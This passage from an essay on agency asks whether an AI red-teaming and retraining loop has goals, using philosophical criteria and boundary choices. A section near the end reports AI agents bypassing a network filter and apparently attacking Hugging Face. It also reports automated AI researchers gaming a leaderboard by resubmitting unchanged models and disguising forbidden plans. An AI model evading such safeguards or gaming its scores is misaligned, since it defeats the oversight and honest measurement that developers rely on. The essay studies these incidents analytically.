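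Babcock and McShea argue that a goal-directed system gets its direction from outside itself. A dung beetle walks away from the dung pile over stones and through grass, guided by polarised light in the sky. In experiments, beetles wearing shields that hid the sky could no longer find their way out. They count even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, but it has almost no agency, because agency requires larger internal structures to control smaller ones. They accept that a bacterium wandering aimlessly therefore has more agency than one moving towards food. By the same reasoning, a loop that ignored attackers would have more agency than one that kept up with them, so their concept of agency does not measure how well a loop pursues security.

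### Optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* without relying on biology. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite disturbances. It includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever is acted on. Builders and their materials form an optimizing system, because the builders will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion do not, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not an optimizing system either, because spilled water does not go back in.

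Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce

(x² − 2)²

If somebody overwrites x while the program is running, the program will still arrive at 1.414, provided the new value is in the basin. The basin is smaller than the set of all numbers the computer can store, which is what Flint takes it to be. A negative x leads to −1.414, and with Flint's step size, a value of 30 makes each correction overshoot further than the last.

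Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- *Duality* is how clearly an observer can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase is highly dual, while a tree growing to full size is not.
- *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change could give the system a different target set and leave it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells can send the robot's vase elsewhere, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley.

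A typical adaptation loop is fairly dual because the service is separate from the red-teamer, judge, trainer and release gate that work on it. Liu and colleagues' self-play system is less dual because it uses one set of weights for both attack and defense.

Flint places optimizing systems between Drexler's AI services and goal-directed agents. Many AI services are not optimizing systems, and goal-directed agents are only a subset of optimizing systems. A neural network that identifies faces is a service but not an optimizing system, a tree is an optimizing system but not an agent, and a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place is an agent. A reviewer of Flint's essay objects that a tree is not an AI system and that Flint gives no AI example for the middle category. The reviewer proposes that agency is optimization plus learning, so that an agent can steer many possible worlds without knowing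 in advance which one it is in.

The log-following loop from the worked example could fill the gap. If attackers switch from *a* to *b*, or somebody re-aims the patch, the loop returns to blocking 74% of attacks. This makes it an optimizing system, although the causal definition does not count it as an agent. By the reviewer's standard, the loop learns which attacks are common but not what its patches do, so it can steer the world only where patches usually work.

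### Recovery in a loop and in a leaking tank

Let a service's *exposure* be the percentage of attack techniques that work against it. In each round, the loop repairs half of the open weaknesses, and attackers then find new ones worth four percentage points:

next exposure = 0.5 × exposure + 4

Exposure settles at 8%, where repairs offset new weaknesses. If a faulty release raises it to 40%, it then falls to 24, 16, 12, 10 and 9%, halving its distance from 8% each time. It approaches 8% from any starting point, so the basin is the whole range from 0 to 100%, and the target set could be 7 to 9%. By Flint's definition, the loop and its attackers together form an optimizing system.

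A leaking tank can behave exactly the same way. Suppose that every hour it loses half its water and then somebody pours in 4 litres. It settles at 8 litres, and if it starts with 40, it will hold 24, 16, 12, 10 and 9 litres after each of the first five hours. Nothing in the tank measures the level or responds to it. Recovery alone therefore does not show that a loop is an agent.

The settling point is also a poor guide to the goal. If the service starts with no weaknesses, its exposure rises towards 8%, through 4, 6, 7 and 7.5%, but nobody running the loop wants that rise. If attackers found weaknesses worth six points per round, the system would settle at 12%. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues more generally that a process's behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined.

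The edge of the loop's basin could be well inside the range of possible exposure. Suppose the trainer can repair at most 25 points per round, and that once exposure passes 60%, news of the easy target attracts enough attackers to add 30 points per round. The loop still recovers from 40% as before, but after a shock to 70%, exposure rises to 75, 80 and 85% over the next three rounds. A developer who tested only moderate shocks would overestimate this loop's robustness.

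### The ball in the valley

The tank is an instance of what Bedau calls the *equilibrium problem*. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any push, so it is both plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes Nagel's own remark that it is an open question whether the difference between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis or sometimes depends on the observer's perspective.

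Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the forces that disturb a goal-directed system be independent of those that restore it, apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. For example, a governor controls a steam engine's speed, but once it is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms. A red-teaming loop meets this condition, because disconnecting the trainer leaves attacks and repairs unconnected. But Bedau replies that shattering the bowl also stops a marble from returning. Plugging the tank's leak has a similar effect, so the condition does not exclude the tank.

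He does not think greater complexity makes a system more purposeful. He imagines a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet, and sees no more purpose in it than in a simple pendulum. He proposes instead that goal-directed behaviour has to be of value to something with interests. A marble in a bowl becomes part of a goal-directed system when a person uses it to check whether a surface is stable. By this standard, a red-teaming loop qualifies because it protects users, but the tank would also qualify if it watered a garden. In both cases the goal could belong to the people involved, so the standard does not settle whether the loop has a goal of its own.

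Flint accepts that the ball in the valley is an optimizing system, but a weak one. It recovers from changes in its position and speed, but putting a barrier in its way or reshaping it into a cube would stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Flint concludes that robustness is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between systems that optimize and those that do not.

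Bedau would reply that the difference is one of kind. But most of his additions make the pendulum more complicated without helping it overcome more obstacles. The rubber band and the balloon would not get the bob past a block of wood. The magnet adds a little robustness, since it would still attract the bob if gravity failed, but Flint could accept that. These examples therefore don't refute Flint's reply, but the reply provides only a ranking by robustness, with no threshold above which a system counts as an agent.

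The ranking also depends on how the observer describes the system. A program that resets a hundred unused counters every round recovers from a hundred kinds of disturbance, but none of them affects the outcome. The observer should therefore count only disturbances that could affect it, such as the loss of a defence.

Okasha doubts that any purely behavioural definition will work. He thinks the most promising common feature of goal-directed processes is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. Some animals compare this represented state with their actual one and act on the difference. The tank has no such inner state. A release gate that accepts only versions with an exposure below 5% stores a target of this kind. The outcome-selecting loop at least records how many attacks each patch blocks, while the log-following loop has no measure of its own success.

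### Stronger disturbances

The reviewer of Flint's essay notes that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant, since a system that moves to its target from anywhere in the basin will do so after any disturbance that leaves it there. The shock to 40% is another starting point. A developer learns more from removing or altering part of the loop than from such a shock. If the change lasts, it is a mechanism intervention in Kenton and colleagues' sense, but the question here is whether exposure recovers. The predictions below use the exposure example with three versions of the loop: one whose program can only fine-tune the service, one whose program can compare several kinds of defence, and one that includes staff who can replace any part.

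| Disturbance | Program that only fine-tunes | Program that compares defences | Loop with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore old weights | Recovers to 8% | Recovers to 8% | Recovers to 8% |
| Disable fine-tuning | Exposure rises 4 points a round | Settles at 12% | Settles at 12% or lower |
| Remove the red-teamer | Exposure rises unnoticed | Exposure rises unnoticed | Recovers if staff notice |
| Invert the judge's labels | Trains the service to fail | Picks the worst defence | Recovers if staff notice |

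Restoring old weights is the easiest test because it changes only the service part of the loop. If the developer has kept the old attacks, the trainer can use them all at once and may well need fewer rounds than it did originally. In a self-play system with shared weights, the reset also removes the attacker's skill, so both sides have to learn again.

Disabling fine-tuning tests whether the loop has Nagel's alternative paths to its goal. Suppose a filter can repair a third of the open weaknesses per round. Exposure rises from 8 to 12% in the round before the loop starts using it. In each later round, the filter repairs four percentage points and attackers add four, so exposure stays at 12%. The loop has found another way to limit attacks but misses its target range of 7 to 9%, so a pass-or-fail test would not show this partial success. Google DeepMind's written warning for Gemini 2.5 is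 a real example of such an alternative, but people thought of it, and a training program that could only adjust weights would not have found it.

Removing the red-teamer is like putting the shield on the beetle, because the trainer still works but has no new failures to learn from. Exposure rises to 12, 16 and 20%, while the loop's recorded failures fall to zero. A developer who judged recovery by those records would conclude that the loop had done extremely well, so someone outside the loop has to measure exposure. If user reports still reveal a tenth of the open weaknesses each round, exposure eventually levels off at 40%. A loop that pursued security by any available means would find a new source of attacks, as staff could do by hiring human testers.

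Inverting the judge's labels tests retargetability. Flint describes the same kind of change to the robot, in which reversing a sign in its code makes it put the ball at the highest point of the valley. In the worked example with families *a* and *b*, inverted labels make the outcome-selecting loop switch to the worse patch, *b*, as in the causal test. If somebody then re-aimed the patch at *a*, the next trial would return it to *b*. If most attacks then came from *b*, the loop would switch to *a*. The loop is as robust as before, but its target is reversed. The log-following loop does not use the labels, so inverting them has no effect on it.

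Retargetability therefore distinguishes the outcome-selecting loop from the tank better than recovery does, because no tiny change reverses anything in the tank. It does not establish agency, since someone can also retarget a thermostat by turning its dial. If a loop's staff notice the inverted labels and restore them, the loop is harder to retarget through the judge, and that resistance is better evidence that it aims at security itself.

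Dickinson's experiments on rats, described by Okasha, suggest another test. Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for a reward, then made the reward undesirable. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. A developer could run a similar test by removing calendar access from the product and seeing whether the loop still defends against calendar attacks. The log-following loop would stop once the old entries left its log, while the outcome-selecting loop would continue if its trials still used stored calendar attacks. Dickinson also required an animal to respond when a different action began to produce the reward. This criterion reverses the verdicts, since only the outcome-selecting loop adjusts when patches start to block the wrong family. Okasha considers the second criterion too strict for animals, but it is easy to test on a loop.

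### Attackers who improve at the same rate

All these tests assume that the observer knows which outcomes belong in the target set. Exposure is an obvious measure, but it can stay flat while both sides improve. Suppose that the loop learns to repair three quarters of the open weaknesses per round, and that attackers learn to add six points instead of four. Exposure still settles at 8%, because

0.25 × 8 + 6 = 8

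An observer who looked only at exposure would conclude that nothing had changed.

Testing old and new versions against old and new attackers would show the difference. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| Exposure of | January's attackers | July's attackers |
|---|---|---|
| January's version | 8% | 60% |
| July's version | 1% | 8% |

The service's ordinary record contains only the two 8% figures, one for each version against the attackers of its own time. The other two figures show that both the defence and the attackers have improved. Shi and colleagues made part of this comparison when they tested Gemini 2.5 on both stored and new attacks.

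A developer can also stop either the attackers or the loop. If attackers find nothing new, exposure falls from 8% to 4%, 2% and then 1%. If the loop stops instead, exposure rises by four points a round. So the loop lowers exposure and attackers raise it, but neither is directed at 8%. Flint's definition applies to the closed system that contains both, so it identifies an equilibrium that may be nobody's goal. The target set for the loop alone should be something like "fewer successes for any fixed group of attackers". This target has no natural end point short of zero, but Flint allows for such targets, giving the example of a person trying to make money, whose bank balance has no upper limit.

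### Whether a robust loop must contain a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a version of the claim that a system must understand its world to cope with every disturbance. They define an agent's *regret* as the difference between the average utility it achieves and the best that any policy could achieve. If an agent's regret stays small after every change in a large class of changes, an observer who knows its policy for each change can almost always reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and they disappear if the agent is always optimal.

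The class consists of *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing its value or swapping two values, together with random mixtures of these. The worked example shows how choices can reveal a model. Suppose that patches always block the family they target, and that the observer replaces a random portion of the attacks with attacks from *b*. If a fraction λ of the attacks stays as it was, family *a* supplies 0.8λ of the total. The best aim changes from *a* to *b* when this falls below one half, at λ = 0.625. An observer who sees only where the agent switches can therefore calculate q:

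0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

Richens and Everitt prove their result by finding many such switching points. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies after such changes. They present this as a more precise form of the *good regulator theorem* of 1970. The older theorem shows only that at least one optimal controller responds to the system's state by a fixed rule, which could be trivial, though people often cite it as proof that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

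However, the new theorem concerns agents that adapt *without retraining*. The agent learns what has changed and must choose well immediately. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them, so the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases to make good decisions.

The outcome-selecting loop can experiment, so with long enough trials it ends up with no regret after any change in p or q, though it stores only two counts. A loop can therefore recover from any number of changes by retraining without containing a causal model.

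The theorem does apply to the loop's data taken together. Richens and Everitt point out that if a learning method finds good policies using data from each changed environment, the causal model must be identifiable from all the data it uses. One trial of the loop is not enough, because blocking rates of 74% and 26% fit p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 or p = 0.8 and q = 0.9 equally well. Another trial with a tool that never misses would give q, and p would follow. The loop discards each set of counts after choosing a patch, but someone who kept the results from many such changes could build the model.

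The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its utility by changing the environment. The worked example can meet this condition if the observer treats the tool's hits and misses as chance events that do not depend on the aim. But once attackers respond to a patch, the choice of patch changes the mix of attacks, and the proof no longer applies. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such decisions.

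A developer could test for the kind of adaptation the theorem covers by announcing a change before it happens. Suppose the developer announces that, from the next round, patches will usually block the wrong family. The outcome-selecting program cannot use the warning. It keeps its patch on *a* until it has run new trials, and until then a newly installed patch might block only 26% of attacks. If the loop includes staff who read the warning and re-aim the patch in time, it still blocks 74%. A loop that could do this for every local intervention would have to contain a causal model, though part of that model might be in the heads of its staff.

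## Where the boundary of the system can be drawn

Whether the staff's knowledge counts as part of the loop depends on where an observer draws the boundary. The observer can choose among at least four nested systems. The smallest is the frozen model. The second adds the trainer and can therefore change its own weights. The third adds the red-teamer, the judge and the release gate, which completes the adaptation loop. The fourth adds the firm, meaning the people who set the objective, pay for the computing and can stop the process.

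| System | Inputs | Actions | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Requests, web pages, emails | Replies, clicks, refusals | Finish the user's task and ignore planted instructions |
| Model and trainer | Also attacks with the judge's labels | Also new weights or filters | Score well with the judge |
| Full loop | Also reports of real attacks, budgets, release rules | Also the release or rejection of versions | Fewer successful attacks on a useful service |
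| Loop and firm | Also revenue, laws, news | Also new objectives, hiring, pauses | Profit, safety, reputation |

Widening the boundary turns inputs and actions into internal events. The judge's label, for example, is an input to a system made up of the model and trainer, but an internal event in the full loop. The boundary also determines which steps the observer considers. In the outcome-selecting loop, the trainer only builds the patches and the release gate compares them, so an observer who considers only the model and trainer leaves out the step that selects for outcomes.

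The boundary is drawn around roles rather than people, so the same person can be inside the system at one time and outside it at another. An engineer who approves releases by a written rule is working as the release gate, which is part of the system. If she later decides the rule is wrong and rewrites it, she is acting for the firm, from outside the system.

### What the agent can change at will

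Sutton and Barto use the working rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment (*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook). A robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles are therefore usually outside the agent. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, since a player can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

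*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* always puts the calculation of rewards outside the agent, even if it happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task. If the judge's label is the reward in a training or red-teaming loop, then the judge belongs to the environment, and the agent is at most the rest of the loop. An observer who wants to include the judge in the agent has to find a reward outside the loop, perhaps in users' complaints or the firm's approval.

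Under a strict reading, the agent is smaller still. In the worked example, the loop can choose which family to aim the patch at but not which family the patch blocks, because the tool misses one time in ten. The patching tool is therefore part of the environment, although most engineers would call it part of the loop, and the agent is little more than the rule that picks the aim.

The boundary can also move. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control grows. If a developer let a training program edit the judge's instructions, the judge would fall inside the boundary. The score would no longer define a task, because the program could give itself full marks. Developers therefore have to enforce this boundary, and they cannot use the rule to check whether they have succeeded.

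Sutton and Barto allow the boundary between agent and environment to be drawn in different places for different purposes, and they allow one robot to contain several agents. In an exercise about driving, they ask whether the driver's actions are movements of the pedals and steering wheel, forces on the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer.

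*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of boundary has mathematical consequences. Suppose a program shrinks the picture from a video game before a learning algorithm receives it. An observer can count the shrinking as part of the environment or the agent. The algorithm behaves the same either way, and any fixed policy earns the same average score. But the best possible policy may differ, and so may the *Bellman error*, which measures how inconsistent a learner's estimates of long-run reward are from one step to the next.

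Performance guarantees can change too. In Jiang's smallest example, two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. The learner cannot tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the observer describes them as one situation with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right on average, and a standard theorem guarantees a reward of 0.5. If the observer describes them as two situations, the prediction has a squared error of 0.25, and the theorem guarantees only

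0.5 − 2 × √0.25 = −0.5

This is useless, since no reward is below 0. The learner and its rewards are the same in both descriptions. Jiang avoids the discrepancy by stating the theorem's assumptions as averages over data that the learner could collect, which gives 0.5 either way.

The worked example is similar if the service can pick a patch for each request. Suppose a sorting program passes on only the overall mix of attacks, so the loop always uses the patch aimed at *a*. The loop blocks 74% of attacks wherever the boundary is drawn. If the sorting program belongs to the environment, 74% is the best any policy can do. If it belongs to the system, the system receives each request whole and could have blocked 90% by matching the patch to the attack. Jiang also describes an extreme boundary at which an ideal agent would know the result of every random event in advance. Such an agent would know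 when the patching tool was about to miss, and would block 100%.

On Everitt and colleagues' measure, the same loop scores 1, 0.6 or 0.48, depending on which of these maximums the observer compares it with.

### A boundary that the system draws itself

In every case so far, an observer has drawn the system's boundary. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue in *Defining Agency* (2009) that a genuine agent has to define its own. If an agent's identity depended on an observer to separate it from its surroundings, that observer would be another agent, who would need another observer, and so on without end.

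This account requires the system to meet two conditions besides being an individual. It must be an active source of its interaction with the environment, meaning it sometimes changes the conditions of that interaction, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. It must also regulate its actions by its own norms. A person with Parkinson's tremors is an individual and the source of the movements, but no norm guides them. When a mother cat moves her kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten benefits by its own norms, but the mother is the active one. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all the conditions. It continually rebuilds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and it dies if it can't.

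By this standard, the frozen model is not an agent, because its developer decides where it begins and ends. The full loop comes slightly closer, since it regularly replaces one of its own parts. But it does not maintain its computers or pay for them, and if the firm kept funding it, it could keep running even while 90% of attacks succeeded. The firm is the best candidate, because it replaces people who leave, earns the money that keeps it going and can go bankrupt. However, the norm this gives the firm is to stay in business, and blocking attacks matters only insofar as it helps the firm do that.

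*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still bases agency on self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium, in which goals take the place of equilibria. This at least excludes a leaking tank, which settles at a water level but does nothing to maintain itself.

Whether a system meets the requirement still depends on where the observer draws its boundary. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) discusses Fred Cummins's suggestion that an observer could treat the mother cat and her kittens as one system. The movement then comes from inside the system, and the system can meet all the conditions. A frozen model is in the kitten's position because it does not make itself safer. If the observer includes the trainer in the system, the improvement has an internal source.

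Tomczyk also argues that a person and a computer program working closely together can form a single agent, even though only the person has intentions. If so, having people in a few of the loop's roles might be enough to make the whole loop an agent.

The regress argument is also weaker than it seems, because it shows only that some agents, not all, must have an identity of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people give an artefact its identity, whereas an organism has its own. A loop's engineers could give it its boundary, and the regress would end with them.

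*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) separates the question of where a system's boundary lies from the question of how an action starts. An action can start inside a system whose boundary somebody else drew, but an observer needs that boundary before they can say the action started inside. The paper also reports McGregor's objection that the conditions in *Defining Agency* are hard to express mathematically.

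### Markov blankets

A *Markov blanket* is a mathematically defined boundary. The blanket of a group of variables is a set of other variables such that, once their values are known, no remaining variable helps predict the group. In a causal graph without cycles, it consists of the group's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses blankets to separate living things from their surroundings, with the senses carrying influences inward and actions carrying them outward. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions blankets as one valid way to formalise an agent's boundary.

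The Markov blanket method finds too many boundaries in a red-teaming pipeline. If attackers affect the training loop only through the attacks it records, and the loop affects attackers only through the model versions it releases, then a full record of attacks and releases statistically separates the two. A full record of the trainer's inputs and outputs separates the trainer from everything else in the same way, and the same is true of the judge. The mathematics provides no basis for choosing among these boundaries.

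The Markov blanket also depends on which variables the observer includes. In the graph D → X → U, D is the patch's aim, X is the family of attacks the patch blocks, and the blanket of D contains only X. If the observer adds a variable for whether the patching tool is working, that variable joins the blanket because it is another cause of X. If attackers and engineers both read about the same new technique, the record of attacks and releases no longer fully separates the two groups.

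In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) object to treating a Markov blanket as a real boundary. Judea Pearl introduced blankets as a tool for reasoning within a model. Bruineberg and colleagues call these *Pearl blankets* and call the supposed physical boundaries of organisms *Friston blankets*. They argue that nobody can derive a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket by mathematics alone. The pipeline supports their argument, since the blanket around the full loop becomes the important one only after someone decides that the release gate matters more than the trainer's input file.

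### Predictive usefulness

Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule for choosing a boundary, in which we choose the one with the most predictive or explanatory power. They leave this to future research and say it is unclear which rules are defensible.

Under this rule, the boundary depends on what the observer wants to predict. The frozen model is the best system to study for predicting whether a browser agent will obey an instruction planted in the next email. Predicting which attacks will still work in six months requires studying the training and red-teaming loop, and predicting whether there will be a release at all may require studying the firm.

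Description length can be used to compare a narrow boundary with a wider one. Suppose a loop releases a patch in ten months of each year and the firm pauses it in the other two. A forecaster who ignores the firm and gives every month a one-in-six chance of a pause needs about 7.8 bits to encode a year of releases and pauses. A forecaster who knows the firm well enough to give the actual event a probability of 0.95 each month needs about 0.9 bits. If describing the firm's aims takes 40 bits, including them starts to shorten the total description during the sixth year. Until then, the narrower system gives the shorter description, even though the firm caused every pause.

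Ohmura and colleagues stress that predicting data is different from explaining the mechanism that produced it. An engineer who wants to prevent another pause has to find out who ordered the last one, even if knowing this saves very few bits.

### Whether a firm can have a goal

If the system includes a firm, the firm may have a goal of its own, or its goal may just be shorthand for what its members want. List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group Agency* that a group can be an agent if its procedures give it reasonably consistent judgements and preferences and lead it to act on them. The group's attitudes depend on those of its members taken together, but may differ from the majority's on a particular question.

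Suppose three people decide on a release, and all agree that a version should go out if and only if it resists attacks and is useful enough.

| | Resists attacks? | Useful enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm votes on the two conditions and applies the rule, it releases a version that two of the three would hold back. If it votes directly on the release, it holds back a version it has judged to meet both conditions. List and Pettit prove that no procedure satisfying a few plausible democratic requirements can always avoid such inconsistencies. To be consistent, the firm must sometimes reach a conclusion that most of its members reject.

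A group's goal can likewise differ from its members' goals. Anna might want quick releases, Ben might want to publish research and Carla might want to keep her job, while a written rule has them ship whichever version blocks the most attacks. Their work then lowers the attack rate, though none of them wants this for its own sake, and new staff who followed the rule would continue to lower it. Procedure also mattered in a similar way in Jørgensen and colleagues' simulated countries. But a rule cannot repair itself, so if it began to cycle through the same versions, as the majority gate did, someone would have to notice and care enough to change it.

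### Selection and its products

Natural selection provides a comparison for the smaller systems, since training produces a model somewhat as selection produces an organism, by keeping variants that do well. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes between treating the organism as an agent that pursues survival and reproduction and treating selection itself as an agent, as biologists do when they write that Mother Nature chooses the fittest. He finds more justification for treating the organism as the agent, as long as its traits work together towards one end, a condition he calls *unity of purpose*. Liu and colleagues' network would fail this condition because its two roles, attacking and defending, have opposite ends.

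A selection process can fail to produce the overall result that its individual steps suggest. When an organism's success depends on what others do, selection can favour a trait at every step and still leave the population less fit. Plain retraining in the earlier defence example has the same structure, so it would be strange to say that it aimed to reduce harm.

But developers can build a release gate that, unlike natural selection, stores a target, compares versions after attackers have reacted, and rejects them all if none is good enough. The comparison with natural selection therefore counts against treating plain retraining as an agent that pursues less harm, but not against treating the loop that compares total harm as one. The causal test, which Everitt used to identify evolution as the agent behind a spinal reflex, requires only that a process respond to consequences, even if it does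 not reduce harm overall.

### What people still decided in 2026

Two pauses at OpenAI are examples of people stopping a training process from outside it. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement-learning training intended for deployment for two weeks in August, after finding that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this training stayed on hold until 28 August.

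The Press Trust of India (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped a training run in September after an agent bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would also pause other training of its most capable models.

These decisions to pause applied to training in general rather than to a particular red-teaming loop, but they would have disrupted any loop that retrained the affected models. The pauses were prompted by the agents' conduct, not by a poor training score. They count as outside interventions if the boundary encloses only the full loop, but as the system's own actions if it also includes the firm.

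Automation is taking over work inside the loop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including obedience to planted instructions. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour per attempt and shared the results on a leaderboard.

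For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Runs that started from a human idea did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and this result is more relevant to the human share.

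People still decided what counted as success. They chose the problems, models, benchmarks and time limits, kept one test hidden, and disqualified any method that significantly damaged general ability. They also barred the agents from training on benchmark data or the outputs of stronger models. Another instance of Claude Opus 4.8 did some of the enforcement by checking the agents' code against these rules.

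The formula for the score was another human decision. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the fraction of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, while another closes 40% on all three. An ordinary average gives the first method 60% and the second 40%, but the geometric mean gives the first zero and the second 40%. With a different formula, the agents might have spent their 48 hours improving a different kind of method.

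Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), pursuing the score in ways that people had ruled out. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier result, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. A lucky resubmission is a success if judged by the score alone, and it counts as cheating only because people wanted something that the score did not fully measure.

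In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a safety audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. People restricted the agent more tightly in this trial, letting it create training data but not invent training methods.

The main experiments used fixed benchmarks, so the agents did not face attackers who adapt. Chen and colleagues also note that an automated researcher has no benchmark to improve against when a failure is too new or rare. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish between directing behaviour at a goal, switching goals and generating new ones. In these terms, the automated researchers directed their behaviour at a goal, while people switched goals and generated new ones.

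### Whether a replaceable goal belongs to the loop

The loop can have a goal of its own even if staff can rewrite the judge's scoring whenever they like. Similarly, a salesperson whose manager sets a new target every quarter still has a target between changes.

A better test keeps the objective fixed and removes the people who control it. If everyone with authority over the scoring left for a month, a fully automated loop would keep choosing patches by their results, without anyone outside having to supply a goal. In a pipeline where a manager evaluates each release herself, selection would stop, so the goal there depends on her.

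It is harder to say which goal the loop has. Suppose that staff discover that a successful attack from *b* does five times as much damage as one from *a*, and change the score to reflect this. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.8, the damage prevented per attack is

aiming at *a*: 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.82

aiming at *b*: 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.98

The loop moves its patch from *a* to *b*, although neither the attackers nor the tool has changed. To an observer who leaves the staff out of the system, the loop appears to switch goals, while one who includes them sees it keep the goal of reducing damage to users and correct how it measures that damage.

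A high score can be the full loop's goal as long as the scoring rule stays the same. Protecting users is a goal of the wider system, which includes the firm, only if someone there would correct the score when it stopped serving them. OpenAI's pauses suggest that its staff will sometimes put other concerns ahead of continued training, at least after a serious incident. If a firm left its scoring rule alone for years and never checked the results, including the firm in the system would add little to an explanation of what its loop does.

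## Why the criteria and boundaries give conflicting verdicts

Two observers can agree on every fact about a loop and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they use different criteria or draw its boundary differently. The table applies each criterion to the outcome-selecting loop at the four boundaries, with "block attacks" as the candidate goal. Each wider boundary adds choices, and the table covers only the added choices. The trainer builds both patches in every round, the release gate installs the one that blocks more attacks, and the firm can rewrite the rules.

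| Criterion | Frozen model | Model and trainer | Full loop | Loop and firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | No: "aims at *a*" already predicts it | No: "builds both patches" already predicts it | Undetermined: the goal helps an outsider but adds nothing for someone who has read the code | Undetermined: needs a record of the firm's decisions |
| MEG | Undetermined: 0 to 0.69 nats, depending on the mix of attacks | No: there is only one option, so the score is zero | Yes: 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options | Undetermined: needs a list of the firm's options and their effects |
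| Causal definition | No: keeps its patch whatever patches do | No: builds the same patches whatever they do | Yes: changes its aim when patches change their effect | Yes: informed staff would redesign a loop that stopped working |
| Coherence | Passes: never chooses between patches | Passes: never chooses between patches | Passes: always takes the higher blocking rate | Undetermined: needs the firm's choices |
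| Robustness | No: stays at 26% after attackers switch families | No: cannot tell which patch to install | Yes: returns to 74% after attackers switch families | Undetermined: depends on whether staff would notice a faulty judge |

The criteria can also conflict at a single boundary. The log-following loop would get the same MEG score as the outcome-selecting loop and recover when attackers switched families, but it would not meet the causal definition.

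Most of these disagreements come from four choices the observer makes: which variables to include, whether to count changes between releases as the system's own adaptation, which goal to test, and how wide a range of situations to cover.

### The variables in the model

Kenton and colleagues use actor-critic training to show the effect of the variables. The actor picks whichever action the critic rates highest, and its score is the critic's rating of that action. The critic loses points according to the squared difference between that rating and the real reward.

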